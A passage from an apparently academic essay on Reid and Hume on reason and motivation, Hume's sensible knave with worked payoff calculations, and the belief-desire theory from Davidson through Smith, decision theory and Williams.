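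Phyllis Vandenberg argues that Reid's use of reason to reach what is good on the whole does not contradict Hume. Much of what Reid says about what causes people to act can be put in Hume's terms. People reason about the consequences of their actions, form an idea of their long-term good, and feel a calm desire for it.

The translation fails for the man who stays for another drink although he admits that going home would be better for him. Hume says the man's preference is not contrary to reason. Reid says everyone will call it foolish and unreasonable, and the man will condemn himself for it. Hume could also call the man foolish, but that would be a criticism of his character, whereas Reid means the man has broken a standard that reason sets. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on how to use "reason" and "passion".

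Reid and Hume also disagree about what reason can compare. Reid says that to estimate the goods of life, we must judge how long they last, how attainable they are, and what "intrinsic worth and dignity" they have. Reason in Hume's sense can predict how long a pleasure will last, but it cannot discover that one pleasure is worthier than another.

As evidence that people can judge such things fairly, Reid points to what they want for those they love. He says a wise man would much rather see his son go through the labours of Hercules with honour than live in endless luxury like Sardanapalus, a legendary king famous for self-indulgence. Reid thinks people judge better for others because their own appetites don't bias them. He may be right, but a father free of that bias still loves his son and admires courage, and Hume could say that these feelings explain his wish.

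### Does reason supply the desire?

The main difficulty for Reid's argument is the move from step 3 to step 4. Wanting to win a chess tournament requires enough reason to understand chess, but many people understand chess and have no desire to win a tournament. Similarly, people may need reason to form the idea of their good on the whole, but get the desire for it from somewhere else.

Hume's theory already includes this desire, because he lists a general appetite for good among the calm passions. He could accept the first five steps and treat the fourth as a fact about the passions human beings happen to have. Reid's wording makes this easy, since he says that people's constitution leads them to seek their good, and Hume could say the same of hunger.

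Reid does suggest something stronger. Like the Welsh philosopher Richard Price, he is "very apt to think" that an intelligent being with the notion of good but no desire for it is a contradiction. If this were true, nobody could understand his own good and be indifferent to it, which would be awkward for Hume. But it would not quite prove that the understanding produces the desire, because two things can always occur together without one producing the other, as an object's shape and size do.

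Reid gives no argument for the contradiction, and it is hard to find one. He says that whatever makes a man happier or more perfect is good. A severely depressed woman may agree that treatment would make the rest of her life happier, but not care. Price could insist that she must want it a little, or that she doesn't fully grasp what she is saying, but neither is obvious. Reid limits the summary of his argument to adults "of a sound mind", which might exclude her. But if having a sound mind includes caring about one's own good, the claim no longer shows that intelligence is enough to produce the desire.

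Reid's argument still corrects the impression, which Hume's image of reason as a slave can give, that people have all their ends before they start to reason. Reasoning lets people want things they could not otherwise have thought of. Later philosophers have tried to show that reasoning can also create the desire for those things.

### Duty

Reid treats duty and a person's good on the whole as separate principles, though he thinks they recommend the same conduct. In his view, most people cannot survey a whole life well enough to work out what is best for them, but anyone of ordinary understanding can know his duty. A sense of duty also tends to move people more than the thought of a distant benefit. He says a brave soldier risks death from a sense of military duty, not from "a cold computation of the good and the ill."

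The soldier's duty could cost him everything else he cares about, so reason might give him two conflicting ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid’s Ethics*, Reid thinks moral considerations deserve priority, and he calls such conflicts imaginary because nobody can lose by doing his duty in a world that God governs wisely and benevolently. Without this belief, the two ends could conflict.

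The reply about good on the whole applies to duty too. A soldier may need reason to understand what his duty is, but his motive could still be a feeling. Reid explains the power of duty partly by guilt, which he says is a sharper reproach than the thought of having mistaken one's own interest. He could answer that people feel guilty because they judge that they have done wrong. That is plausible, but Hume thinks the judgement depends on a feeling of disapproval, and the soldier's case doesn't show otherwise.

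### Motives as advice

In Essay IV Reid argues against philosophers who held that a person's motives necessarily determine what she does. He thinks they treat minds like matter, as if every action were proportional to the force of the motives behind it. He says a motive is something people conceive, not an existing thing that pushes them. He compares it to advice, which "leaves a man still at liberty".

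Suppose a mechanic advises a woman to sell her car because it will soon need expensive repairs. His advice influences her without pushing her, and she can still keep the car. If motives work like this, Hume's claim that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion wrongly assumes that motives push. A person's judgement that she ought to keep her temper could count against acting on her anger without pushing against it.

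But Reid does not think all motives work like this. He says hunger and anger act immediately on the will, and compares two opposed animal motives to two forces pushing a man in contrary directions. Only rational motives "convince, but they do not impel", unless they arouse hope, fear or desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he has no unified account of motives.

Hume could also reply to the comparison with advice that people usually take advice only when it concerns something they care about. The mechanic's warning would not interest a woman about to give the car away. Reid says that a person can be convinced of what she ought to do without any passion, and he counts this conviction as a motive. But Hume disputes that such a conviction would influence someone who cared about nothing, and the comparison with advice does not settle the question.

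### Does the strongest motive always win?

Reid's best argument in Essay IV is about the claim that the strongest motive always prevails. He asks how anyone can tell which motive is strongest. Motives of the same kind are easy to compare, since a bribe of a thousand pounds is stronger than a bribe of a hundred, but money and fame are much harder to compare. If the strongest motive is defined as the one that prevails, the claim means only that "the strongest motive is the strongest motive."

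A defender could say that strength is what causes a motive to win, as weight tips a scale. Reid answers that this assumes motives cause actions, which he denies. He compares conflicting motives to lawyers arguing before a judge. A lawyer's winning doesn't prove that he was the more powerful speaker, because "The sentence is in the power of the judge, not of the advocate."

Reid then offers two tests of strength that do not depend on which motive wins. By the animal test, the stronger motive is the one that takes more effort to resist. By the rational test, it is the one that a person's duty and real happiness require her to follow. Suppose a recovering alcoholic passes a pub. His craving is stronger by the animal test, and his reasons for staying sober are stronger by the rational test. He may walk on despite the craving or go in despite the reasons, so the strongest motive by either test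 can lose.

This is less of a problem for Hume than for the people Reid has in mind. The inertness argument does not use the claim that the strongest motive wins. Hume would also agree that the man can overcome his craving, since a violent passion need not be a strong one. But if the man's walking on is the only evidence that his calm desire to stay sober was stronger, the strength of that desire does not explain why he walked on.

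Hume could measure the strength of the man's desire by what he did on other occasions. If he has walked past the pub every night for a year and has stopped seeing his drinking friends, we already have evidence before tonight that the desire is strong. Measuring strength this way makes the claim informative, but it also means the claim could turn out false on some nights. Reid could accept this, since he thinks people can often infer actions from motives "with great probability, but never with absolute certainty".

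Reid also denies that every deliberate action has a motive. A man who owes a guinea and has two hundred of them will pay with one, though he has no reason to prefer it to the others. This shows only that he had no motive for choosing that coin; he may still have had a motive for paying. But Reid adds that it is arbitrary to suppose the man has a motive he is not conscious of. *Human Motivation in Thomas Reid* contrasts this with Leibniz, who allowed subtle reasons that people do not notice. Reid's complaint would also apply to Hume's calm passions if people did not feel them at all.

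### How much depends on agents as causes?

The objection about the strongest motive does not depend on Reid's theory of free will. Someone who believes that every action has a sufficient cause can also agree that, if we measure a motive's strength by whether the person acts on it, the claim that people act on their strongest motive is trivial.

The comparison with advice depends much more on the theory, because advice does nothing unless someone decides whether to take it. Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, defines moral liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". He thinks that only agents are causes in the strict sense, so when the woman sells her car, she, not her motives, causes the sale. Hume requires much less of a cause. On his view, motives of a certain kind cause actions of a certain kind if they are regularly followed by them, whether or not the motives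 push anyone.

Reid's theory also brings him closer to Hume than he seems to have noticed. In Keith Lehrer's summary of Reid, the rational principles inform people of their good and their duty, but the agent has the power to will the corresponding actions or not. Two people could be equally convinced that they ought to stop drinking, yet only one might stop. So on Reid's view, as on Hume's, reason alone does not produce an action. Hume thinks an action also requires a passion, while Reid thinks it requires an agent who uses his power to act.

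Hume could then ask why one of the two drinkers followed reason's advice and the other did not. If Reid cites a further motive, Hume can ask why only one of them acted on it. If Reid says that one drinker simply used his power to stop, Reid has not explained why that drinker stopped and the other did not. Reid thinks people know they have this power partly because they are conscious of an effort when they choose. But Hume, who thinks the will is only an impression, could reply that the feeling of effort is no evidence of that power.

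## Can the sensible knave be argued into justice?

In the *Conclusion* of the moral *Enquiry*, Hume admits that no argument is likely to satisfy a man who feels no reluctance to cheat. He calls this man a "sensible knave", where "sensible" means level-headed. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, so he generally follows the rule, but he cheats when he can gain a good deal without noticeably harming society.

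The knave is a useful test of Hume's view of reason because he is neither ignorant nor confused. If reasoning cannot give anyone a new ultimate end, an argument for honesty has to appeal to something the knave already wants, and he wants to do well for himself. Hume had made his task harder a few paragraphs earlier by asking what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that all the duties it recommends are also "the true interest of each individual". He thinks temperance, good manners and kindness meet this standard easily, and he has doubts only about justice.

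### Why justice is the hard case

Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean respect for property, and he treats promise-keeping in much the same way. He thinks the rules of property are conventions that people developed because goods are scarce and easy to take and human generosity is limited. These conventions did not need an explicit agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the example of two people rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised to. Similarly, each person leaves other people's goods alone when he sees that everyone benefits if they all do so.

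A kind act usually does some good by itself, but a just act may not. If a woman takes soup to a sick neighbour, the neighbour is better off even if no one else in the street is kind. In Hume's example of a just act that does no good by itself, someone repays a loan to a "seditious bigot" who will put the money to bad use. The benefit of justice comes from people generally following its rules, because they can save, lend and trade only if they can rely on those rules.

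In a small group everyone can see the trouble that a theft causes, but in a large society a single breach may do no noticeable harm. Suppose a man adds £200 to an insurance claim after a burglary. If the insurer has a million customers and passes the cost on to them, each pays a fiftieth of a penny. Insurance would become very expensive if everyone did this, but as Pigden points out in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, secret cheating sets no bad example, because nobody knows about it.

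Hume can explain why most people would still feel uneasy about padding the claim. They sympathise with the victims of injustice, even distant ones, and come to disapprove of their own unjust acts in the same way. Parents and politicians strengthen this feeling. But this explanation gives someone who lacks the feeling no reason to acquire it.

### When cheating pays

Thomas Hobbes had already discussed a similar figure in *Leviathan*, the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement after the other party has kept it. In a passage quoted in *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009), Hobbes replied that such a man can stay in society only through other people's errors, which he cannot reasonably count on. Hume similarly warns in the *Treatise* that anyone who breaks a promise risks "the penalty of never being trusted again". The knave accepts this warning and cheats only when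 he is unlikely to be caught.

A modern example shows how the knave can be right about his interest. Two traders deal with each other every month. When both are honest, each gets 3 that month. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5. If they distrust each other, each gets 1. Each future month counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it. A trader who discovers that his partner has cheated him never trusts that partner again.

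gain from cheating once = 5 − 3 = 2

loss if detected = (3 − 1) × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 × 9 = 18

Cheating pays if the gain of 2 is greater than the expected loss, which is 18 times the chance of detection, so the chance must be below 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 0.9, so the knave cheats. At 20 per cent it is 3.6, so he deals honestly. He does better on average than a trader who is always honest because he cheats only when the risk is low enough.

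The warning from Hobbes and Hume works well against people who cheat openly. If detection were certain, a person would gain by cheating only if they valued each month less than half as much as the one before. Vanderschraaf adds that the warning depends on how other people behave. If they trust everyone whatever happens, even a known cheat can keep exploiting them, and if the community is about to break up, he has little future trade to lose.

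Vanderschraaf also imagines a Foole with a magic ring that completely conceals who he is. One reply is that if he commits enough injustices, people may stop trusting anyone, and he will lose the benefits of their trust too. This gives a hidden cheat a reason for restraint, but the sensible knave already cheats too seldom to destroy the trust he profits from.

The calculation also leaves out how the trader feels about cheating. If he would feel guilt that he counts as a loss of 2, he gains nothing by cheating even if nobody could ever find out. Much of Hume's answer concerns losses of this kind.

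### What Hume says in reply

Hume begins by admitting that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. If the man's heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy, he has lost "a considerable motive to virtue". Hume says we can expect him to act accordingly, but does not say that he has made a mistake.

Hume then turns to peace of mind. He claims that "ingenuous natures", meaning frank and honourable people, dislike treachery too strongly for any profit to outweigh it, and that they need a clear conscience to be happy. This argument can persuade only readers who are already honest. Pigden observes that the claim is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. Hume also says that peace of mind and integrity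 will be important to every honest man "who feels the importance of them", but the knave doesn't feel their importance.

Hume had been less careful in the *Treatise*. In a passage quoted in *Hume's Ethics*, he claimed that a mind that has failed in its part towards society "will never be able to bear its own survey", but the knave can bear his quite well. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) adds in a note that the question is whether to have a conscience at all, which can't be answered by pointing out that guilt hurts people who have one.

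Hume's next point does address the knave. He says that knaves who mean to cheat "with moderation and secrecy" often give in to a strong temptation and lose their reputation for good. This fits his view that people find it hard to keep a calm resolution when a pleasure is near. A man who plans to steal only small sums may take a large one when he finds himself alone with it. If he knows he has this weakness, he might do better to be honest all the time.

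A more disciplined knave can ignore this advice. Eventually being caught also doesn't show that a knave miscalculated. Suppose the trader cheats every month, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught each time. He has about a 64 per cent chance of being caught within twenty months, but the expected value of all his trade, with later months discounted as before, is about 38, compared with 30 for an honest trader.

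Finally, Hume argues that even knaves who are never caught are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up their good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Conversation, study, health and the beauties of nature cost little, and he thinks they bring more pleasure than luxury does. The appeal to self-respect again persuades only the honest, but the claim about luxury could persuade the knave too. If he cheats to buy things that will bore him within a month, reasoning can correct his expectation that they will please him, just as it can correct a mistaken belief that a fruit is delicious.

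But the knave may know his own tastes well, and some people do enjoy luxury. Others need money for the simple pleasures Hume recommends, which can require books or medicine. A man who pads his insurance claim can also still enjoy good conversation.

Just before he introduces the knave, Hume says that people who fail in their duty to society would often like to be generous and humane, but do not feel that they are. So even if the knave decided that honest people lead happier lives, that belief alone would not make him honest. He might try to train himself, as Hume thinks people can train other passions, but he would start without the feeling that makes honesty pleasant.

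### Is the knave really sensible?

Pigden thinks the sensible knave is rational, and that this follows naturally from Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. The knave may know that what he does is wrong, just as Lo's Martian could know that an act is wrong without having any moral feelings. If such beliefs move people only with the help of a passion, and the knave lacks it, he can know he is doing wrong and remain unmoved. Some philosophers would insist that a rational person must at least care about his long-term interest. Pigden replies that the knave does care about it, and that cheating sometimes serves it.

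"Rational" here means good at pursuing one's own interest, since in Hume's strict sense the knave's conduct is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. An honest woman who claims only what the burglar took is therefore not being foolish, because she wants to be honest and gets what she wants.

Hume's early critics thought this conclusion discredited his theory. Pigden quotes George Gleig, who wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1797 that Hume gives a man no adequate motive to refrain from secretly stealing from "a worthless miser". William Belsham, in 1789, compared removing the afterlife from morality to abolishing the penal laws. Both thought religion could supply what Hume's theory lacked. Pigden answers that critics who call knavery irrational assume what they need to prove, and that even if having no answer to the knave would be a disaster, this does not show that an answer exists.

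Anyone who gives the religious reply, that God detects and punishes every crime, also concedes a good deal to Hume. In the traders' terms, this reply raises the chance of detection to 100 per cent and makes the loss enormous. A knave who believed this would behave honestly, but only from self-love, as Hutcheson had said of people who obey God for a reward.

Gleig adds that the thief might be a generous man who gives the miser's money to the poor, which raises another problem that Hume does not discuss. Such a thief is not heartless, but he lacks the particular dislike of dishonesty on which Hume relies. Hume traces that dislike partly to upbringing. A kind person who learned this might reasonably wonder whether to obey it when a secret theft would do more good than harm. Hume could tell her that property needs general rules, but that explains why society should have the rules, not why she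 should follow them on this occasion.

Pigden also argues that Hume was too optimistic about how well the virtues other than justice serve self-interest. His example is Mr Elliot in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, who lives off his friends the Smiths when he is poor and leads them into the extravagance that ruins them. When Mrs Smith is a widow and an invalid, he refuses to help her recover some property. He steals nothing, and he ends the novel rich and still likely to inherit a title. Hume thought that ungrateful and unkind people lose other people's goodwill, but Pigden points out that wealth, rank and charm can protect them. One character in a novel cannot show how often this happens. But Mr Elliot's story is believable enough to cast doubt on Hume's claim that, justice aside, self-interest never gives "the smallest pretext" for preferring vice.

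### A flaw in the theory, or the limit of argument?

David Gauthier thinks the knave exposes a flaw in Hume's account of justice. His *Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave* (1992) starts from a difficulty in the *Treatise*. Hume says that an act can be a duty only if people have some motive to do it besides a sense of duty, and that they have no such motive for keeping promises. It seems to follow that keeping promises is not a duty, and that people who keep them out of a sense of duty are making a mistake.

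Gauthier then offers a reading on which Hume avoids this result. On this reading, people have a real obligation to be just, which comes from their interest in having the rules, and their moral obligation may be related to it. But the knave can then object to the theory itself. If the obligation comes from interest, it is hard to see what obliges him when his interest lies in cheating. According to Gauthier, whom Baier quotes, the knave's message is that human society "lacks any moral foundation".

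Annette Baier replies that Gauthier has separated justice from the rest of Hume's account of human nature. In a passage quoted in *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave*, she denies that there is a neutral "rational point of view" from which to choose between the knave's idea of his interest and an honest person's. A person's true interest depends on what that person values. She concludes that "Hume's reply to the knave is exactly what it should be."

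Baier's reply defends the honest person well, but it also means that Hume cannot keep his promise to show that every duty is in the true interest of each individual. If true interest depends on a person's values, justice is not always in the knave's true interest, and Gauthier is right on that point.

The knave may still have an obligation to be just, because an impartial observer can disapprove of his character whether or not honesty would benefit him. Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's knave and the interests of justice*, defends Hume along these lines. Interest explains how the practices of justice arise, and a separate stage of Hume's account explains why people judge them morally. A practice can exist because it benefits people generally, even if some of the acts it requires do not benefit the person who does them. This answers the charge that obligation disappears whenever cheating is to someone's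 advantage, but it does not give the knave a motive to be just. The motives Baldwin discusses apparently depend on other people knowing what someone has done.

Some critics suspect that Hume saw the difficulty and tried to hide it. According to *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014), Gauthier thinks Hume tried to conceal the error, and Marcia Baron accuses him of telling a "noble lie" by calling justice a virtue without believing it is one. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* suggests, more mildly, that Hume knew his reply fails but offered it because it is generally true and does good. Hume does say that truths harmful to society "will yield to errors, which are salutary and advantageous". But if he wanted to hide the problem, it is odd that he stated the knave's case so clearly and then admitted he could not satisfy the knave.

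Moral rationalists might claim to do better. John Balguy thought that people without any natural compassion could still help someone in distress "merely from the reason of the thing". If he was right, the knave could also come to act justly by understanding why he should. The knave is not evidence against Balguy, because Hume invented him and stipulated that he is both clear-headed and unmoved. Evidence about real people who seem unmoved by moral judgements is also open to dispute.

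The rationalist may say instead that the knave has a reason to be just even if no argument will move him. Bernard Williams later denied that people have reasons unconnected with anything they care about, and Dorsey notes that if Hume held such a view, he would have serious difficulty showing that justice gives the knave any reason. A rationalist can reply that the knave plainly has a reason not to rob people, so reasons cannot depend on desires in this way. Each side then uses the knave to support a view about reasons it already holds.

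Hume also had a practical response, which was to change the incentives. In an essay that Pigden quotes, Hume accepts the maxim that people designing a government should suppose every man a knave, although he thinks most men are not. If inspections raised the trader's chance of detection from 5 to 15 per cent, each act of cheating would gain him 2 but cost him 2.7 on average, so he would deal honestly for as long as the inspections lasted.

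## What is the belief-desire theory, and what supports it?

The belief-desire theory, also called the Humean theory of motivation, is the view that a desire and a belief together produce every intentional action. The agent wants some end and believes that what she is doing serves it. For example, a trader who stops cheating when inspections begin still wants as much money as before, but he now thinks he will probably be caught.

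According to the belief-desire theory, a person does something intentionally only if she desires some end, believes that her action will bring about that end or is a way of achieving it, and acts because of this desire and belief. Neither the desire nor the belief is enough alone. A thirsty man walks past a drinking fountain if he doesn't know it is there, and so does a man who knows about it but doesn't want water.

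The belief can be false, and the theory does not specify where the desire came from. Even if the smoker's fear of cancer came entirely from what his doctor told him, he would still have acted from a belief and a desire. Whether a belief can create a desire without the help of an earlier desire is a separate question.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

The modern form of the theory owes most to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason for the action and claimed that it also causes the action.

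Davidson imagines that he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not give him a reason for alerting the prowler, because he did not know he was doing so. A belief and a desire therefore explain an action only under some descriptions of it.

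Davidson used "pro attitude" broadly, to cover moral views, social conventions and the sense of duty as well as a lifelong love of children or a passing whim. The agent need not think the action worthwhile. For example, a man might want all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally drink one, without ever believing that it was worth doing.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Some thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it as part of a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm before a turn, and we understand the movement once we know that he is signalling.

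Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. Suppose the driver knows he ought to signal, but raises his arm only to wave at a friend. Signalling would make just as much sense of the movement, but the right explanation is that he raised his arm *because* he wanted to wave. Davidson took this "because" to be causal. His argument strongly challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes, though it does not rule out other accounts of "because".

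The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose a waiter wants to spill soup on a rude customer and knows that he could do it by letting go of the bowl. The thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he drops the bowl. His desire and belief caused the spill, but he did not spill the soup intentionally. Davidson at first hoped to state what is sufficient for intentional action, but he later concluded that nobody could do so without using the notion of intention itself.

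### How far is this from Hume?

For Hume, the desire in a belief-desire pair is a passion. People feel it at least faintly, and unless it is an instinct, it comes from pleasure or pain. Davidson did not require a feeling or a prospect of pleasure. If a man pays his taxes because he thinks it is his duty, his sense of duty is already what Davidson called a pro attitude, and there is no need to look for a calm passion behind it.

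This makes the theory easier to defend than Hume's, but less useful against rationalists such as Clarke, who could say that reason gave the man his pro attitude.

Davidson also relied less than Hume on regularities. He thought we can explain an action by its reasons without knowing any strict law that connects them. We can know that a woman took her umbrella because she hates getting wet, although many people who hate getting wet leave theirs at home.

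Scholars disagree about whether Hume held the belief-desire theory. In the prologue to *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden warns that "Humean" doctrines are sometimes not Hume's, and adds that ideas can improve as they change.

### Direction of fit

Hume spoke of copies, whereas modern Humeans usually appeal to direction of fit, the difference between states that should match the world and states that the world should be made to match. Their standard illustration comes from a passage in G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) that Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*.

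A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose that both lists say "coffee" but the man has bought tea. The shopper bought the wrong thing and can correct his mistake by exchanging the tea for coffee, whereas the detective wrote the wrong thing and can correct his by changing "coffee" to "tea". Swapping the packets would also make the detective's record accurate, but his job is only to record what the man buys.

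A desire is like a shopper's list of what to buy, and a belief is like a detective's list of what the shopper bought. Both lists can name the same items, but they relate to the shopping differently. A Humean can therefore accept that desires are about things and still deny that they are true or false.

Anscombe was comparing practical thought with what she called speculative thought. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that "direction of fit" is a later name for the difference. Most writers say that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires a world-to-mind one, but lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe desires as "mind-world", so checking what a writer means is safer than relying on the label.

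### Smith's argument

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used direction of fit to argue that motivation always requires a desire:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Anyone who has a goal is in a state that the world is to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world is to fit is to have a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

A belief about means completes the explanation, since a goal alone does not tell anyone how to reach it.

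Smith replaced the metaphor of fit with a difference in what people are disposed to do. In a later version that Sobel and Copp quote, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so. A desire that it be so tends to remain, and disposes the person to bring it about. Suppose a woman believes that there is bread in the cupboard, and her husband wants there to be some. When they open the cupboard and see that it is empty, her belief disappears, but his desire remains and leads him to go to the shop. Neither disposition has to involve a feeling, so the student who revised instead of going to a party may have wanted to revise without noticing any such desire.

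Sobel and Copp give cases that do not fit the definitions. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. No appearance will shake a man's belief that two and two make four. A fair-weather fan wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but stops wanting it when they start to lose.

Smith could say that the driver would change her mind if she took the appearance to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, which is what he was supposed to be explaining. Sobel and Copp think a normative definition has a similar problem. If a belief is a state that ought to change when it is false, we still need to know why a mismatch with the world makes a belief false but a desire only unsatisfied.

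These objections count against explaining belief and desire from scratch. They are weaker against Smith's argument about motivation, which could begin from states we already know how to recognise. Sobel and Copp mention that the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone did not think Smith was offering an analysis of belief.

### Is the conclusion true by stipulation?

A bigger worry for the argument about motivation is that Smith's definitions may guarantee its conclusion. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. Because hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit of desires, Smith adopted Davidson's wider term "pro attitude". But as the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. Qu made the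 same complaint about Stroud's definition of wanting.

Smith's definitions do have some content, because they contrast desire with belief. When the couple see that the cupboard is empty, no single state can tend both to disappear and to remain. If motivation requires a state that tends to remain, a belief that there is bread cannot also be the desire for bread.

But the definitions allow a state to behave like a belief about one thing and like a desire for another. Suppose a woman thinks that she ought to return an umbrella. If she discovers that the umbrella is her own, this thought will tend to disappear, as a belief would. Until then, it may also dispose her to return the umbrella, as a desire would. If Smith calls her thought a desire because it moves her, a rationalist can reply that it is also a belief. If Smith denies that a belief could move her in this way, he is assuming what the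 argument was meant to prove.

Philip Pettit replied to Smith in the same journal within a year. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), he complained that Smith had neither brought out nor settled the central issue between the two sides. That seems right, because Smith's argument shows that people who act have goals, which few rationalists would deny.

### Probability times utility

The theory gets better support from its success in explaining and predicting choices. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives it a precise form. Davidson knew this subject well, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* much of his early work was in it. Its central formula is:

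expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

The probabilities represent the person's beliefs, since they measure how confident she is that each outcome will follow. The utilities represent her desires, since they measure how much she wants each outcome. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. She gives a utility of 10 to staying dry with nothing to carry, 7 to carrying an umbrella whether or not it rains, and 0 to getting soaked.

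take the umbrella = (0.4 × 7) + (0.6 × 7) = 7

leave it at home = (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6

She takes it. If the sky then clears and she lowers her estimate of the chance of rain to 20 per cent, leaving it at home is worth (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 10) = 8, so she leaves it. Her choice changes because her beliefs have changed, even though her desires are the same.

Her small son also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain, and he dislikes carrying an umbrella as much as she does. But he loves getting drenched and gives it a utility of 10. For him, leaving the umbrella is worth (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 10) = 10, so he leaves it at home. He shares his mother's original beliefs but chooses differently because his desires are different.

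The formula also uses utilities to compare the strength of competing desires, which Davidson's primary reasons leave out. The man's yen to drink paint explains why drinking it appealed to him, but not why the yen outweighed his wish to stay healthy.

If someone gave every outcome the same utility, every action would have the same expected utility, whatever the probabilities. This is Hume's claim that reasoning would not move a person who was indifferent to everything. But here the claim follows by arithmetic, because beliefs enter the expected-utility formula only as weights on utilities. A rationalist can use the same formula and say that a woman gives a high utility to visiting her aunt because she believes it is her duty. The rationalist would still have to answer David Lewis, who later used decision theory to argue that desires are not beliefs about what is good.

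The formula helps answer the charge that the theory is empty. A stranger who sees the woman leave without her umbrella can't tell whether she thinks rain is unlikely or doesn't mind getting wet. If she has also hung her washing outside, she probably thinks rain is unlikely. The beliefs and desires that explain one choice have to explain her other choices too, so an explanation that fits only one would be suspect. People follow the formula only roughly, but well enough for others to predict much of what they do.

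### Being moved and having a reason

The belief-desire theory is about what moves people to act. Another view named after Hume is about what people have reason to do. This view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls the Humean theory of reasons, is that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires.

An example from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) shows the difference between what explains an action and what is a reason for it. A man wants a gin and tonic, and believes that a bottle contains gin when it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why. Williams allows that the man acts rationally, given his false belief, but denies that he has a reason to drink the stuff, even though he thinks he has one.

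So a motivating reason can exist without a normative one, while the leak over the office door was a normative reason that motivated nobody. Some philosophers would say that the man with the petrol does have a kind of reason to drink. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes subjective reasons, which depend on the situation as the agent understands it, from objective reasons, which depend on the actual situation. Williams's man has a subjective reason to drink but no objective one.

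### Williams on internal reasons

Williams argues that what a person has reason to do depends on her "subjective motivational set", which includes her loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as her desires. He thinks she has a reason to do something if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating from this set without relying on false beliefs. He calls such reasons internal. Deliberating involves more than finding means to an end. She might work out what would make for an entertaining evening, put two plans in an order that allows her to carry out both, or imagine a new job so vividly that she no longer wants it.

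An external reason would be one that a person has whatever her motivations. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family could say that there is a reason for him to join all the same. Williams's argument against them goes roughly like this:

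1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join for that reason.
2. An external reason could not explain his joining by itself, because he could have it without being motivated at all. He would have to come to believe in it.
3. He would have to reach this belief by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family made a moving speech.
4. Correct deliberation has to start from motivations he already has.
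5. If it could lead from these to joining, he had an internal reason all along. If it could not, he has no way to reach the new motivation rationally.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen joined the army. He accepts that critics can call a person cruel or selfish, but thinks also calling that person irrational is "bluff".

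The argument depends most on step 4. Burnet would have said that someone can deliberate correctly by grasping a self-evident truth about what is worth doing, whatever he wanted before. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, held that all reasons are external, not just some. Williams says he sees no reason to think anyone could rationally acquire a motivation without starting from an earlier one, but this claim is close to the one in dispute.

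### Holding one view without the other

Readers often take Williams to be arguing from the belief-desire theory. On this interpretation, reasons must be able to motivate, only desires can motivate people, and so people have reasons only if they have suitable desires. The argument has a gap, because a person who could be motivated under some conditions need not have the relevant desire now. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood Williams, and defends a different interpretation.

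Williams's view that reasons depend on motivations does not require the belief-desire theory. Someone who thinks that beliefs motivate people without a separate desire can still accept it. Williams himself grants, at least for the sake of argument, that believing something to be a reason may itself motivate a person. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, that belief could become one of his motivations, and his reasons would then depend partly on it.

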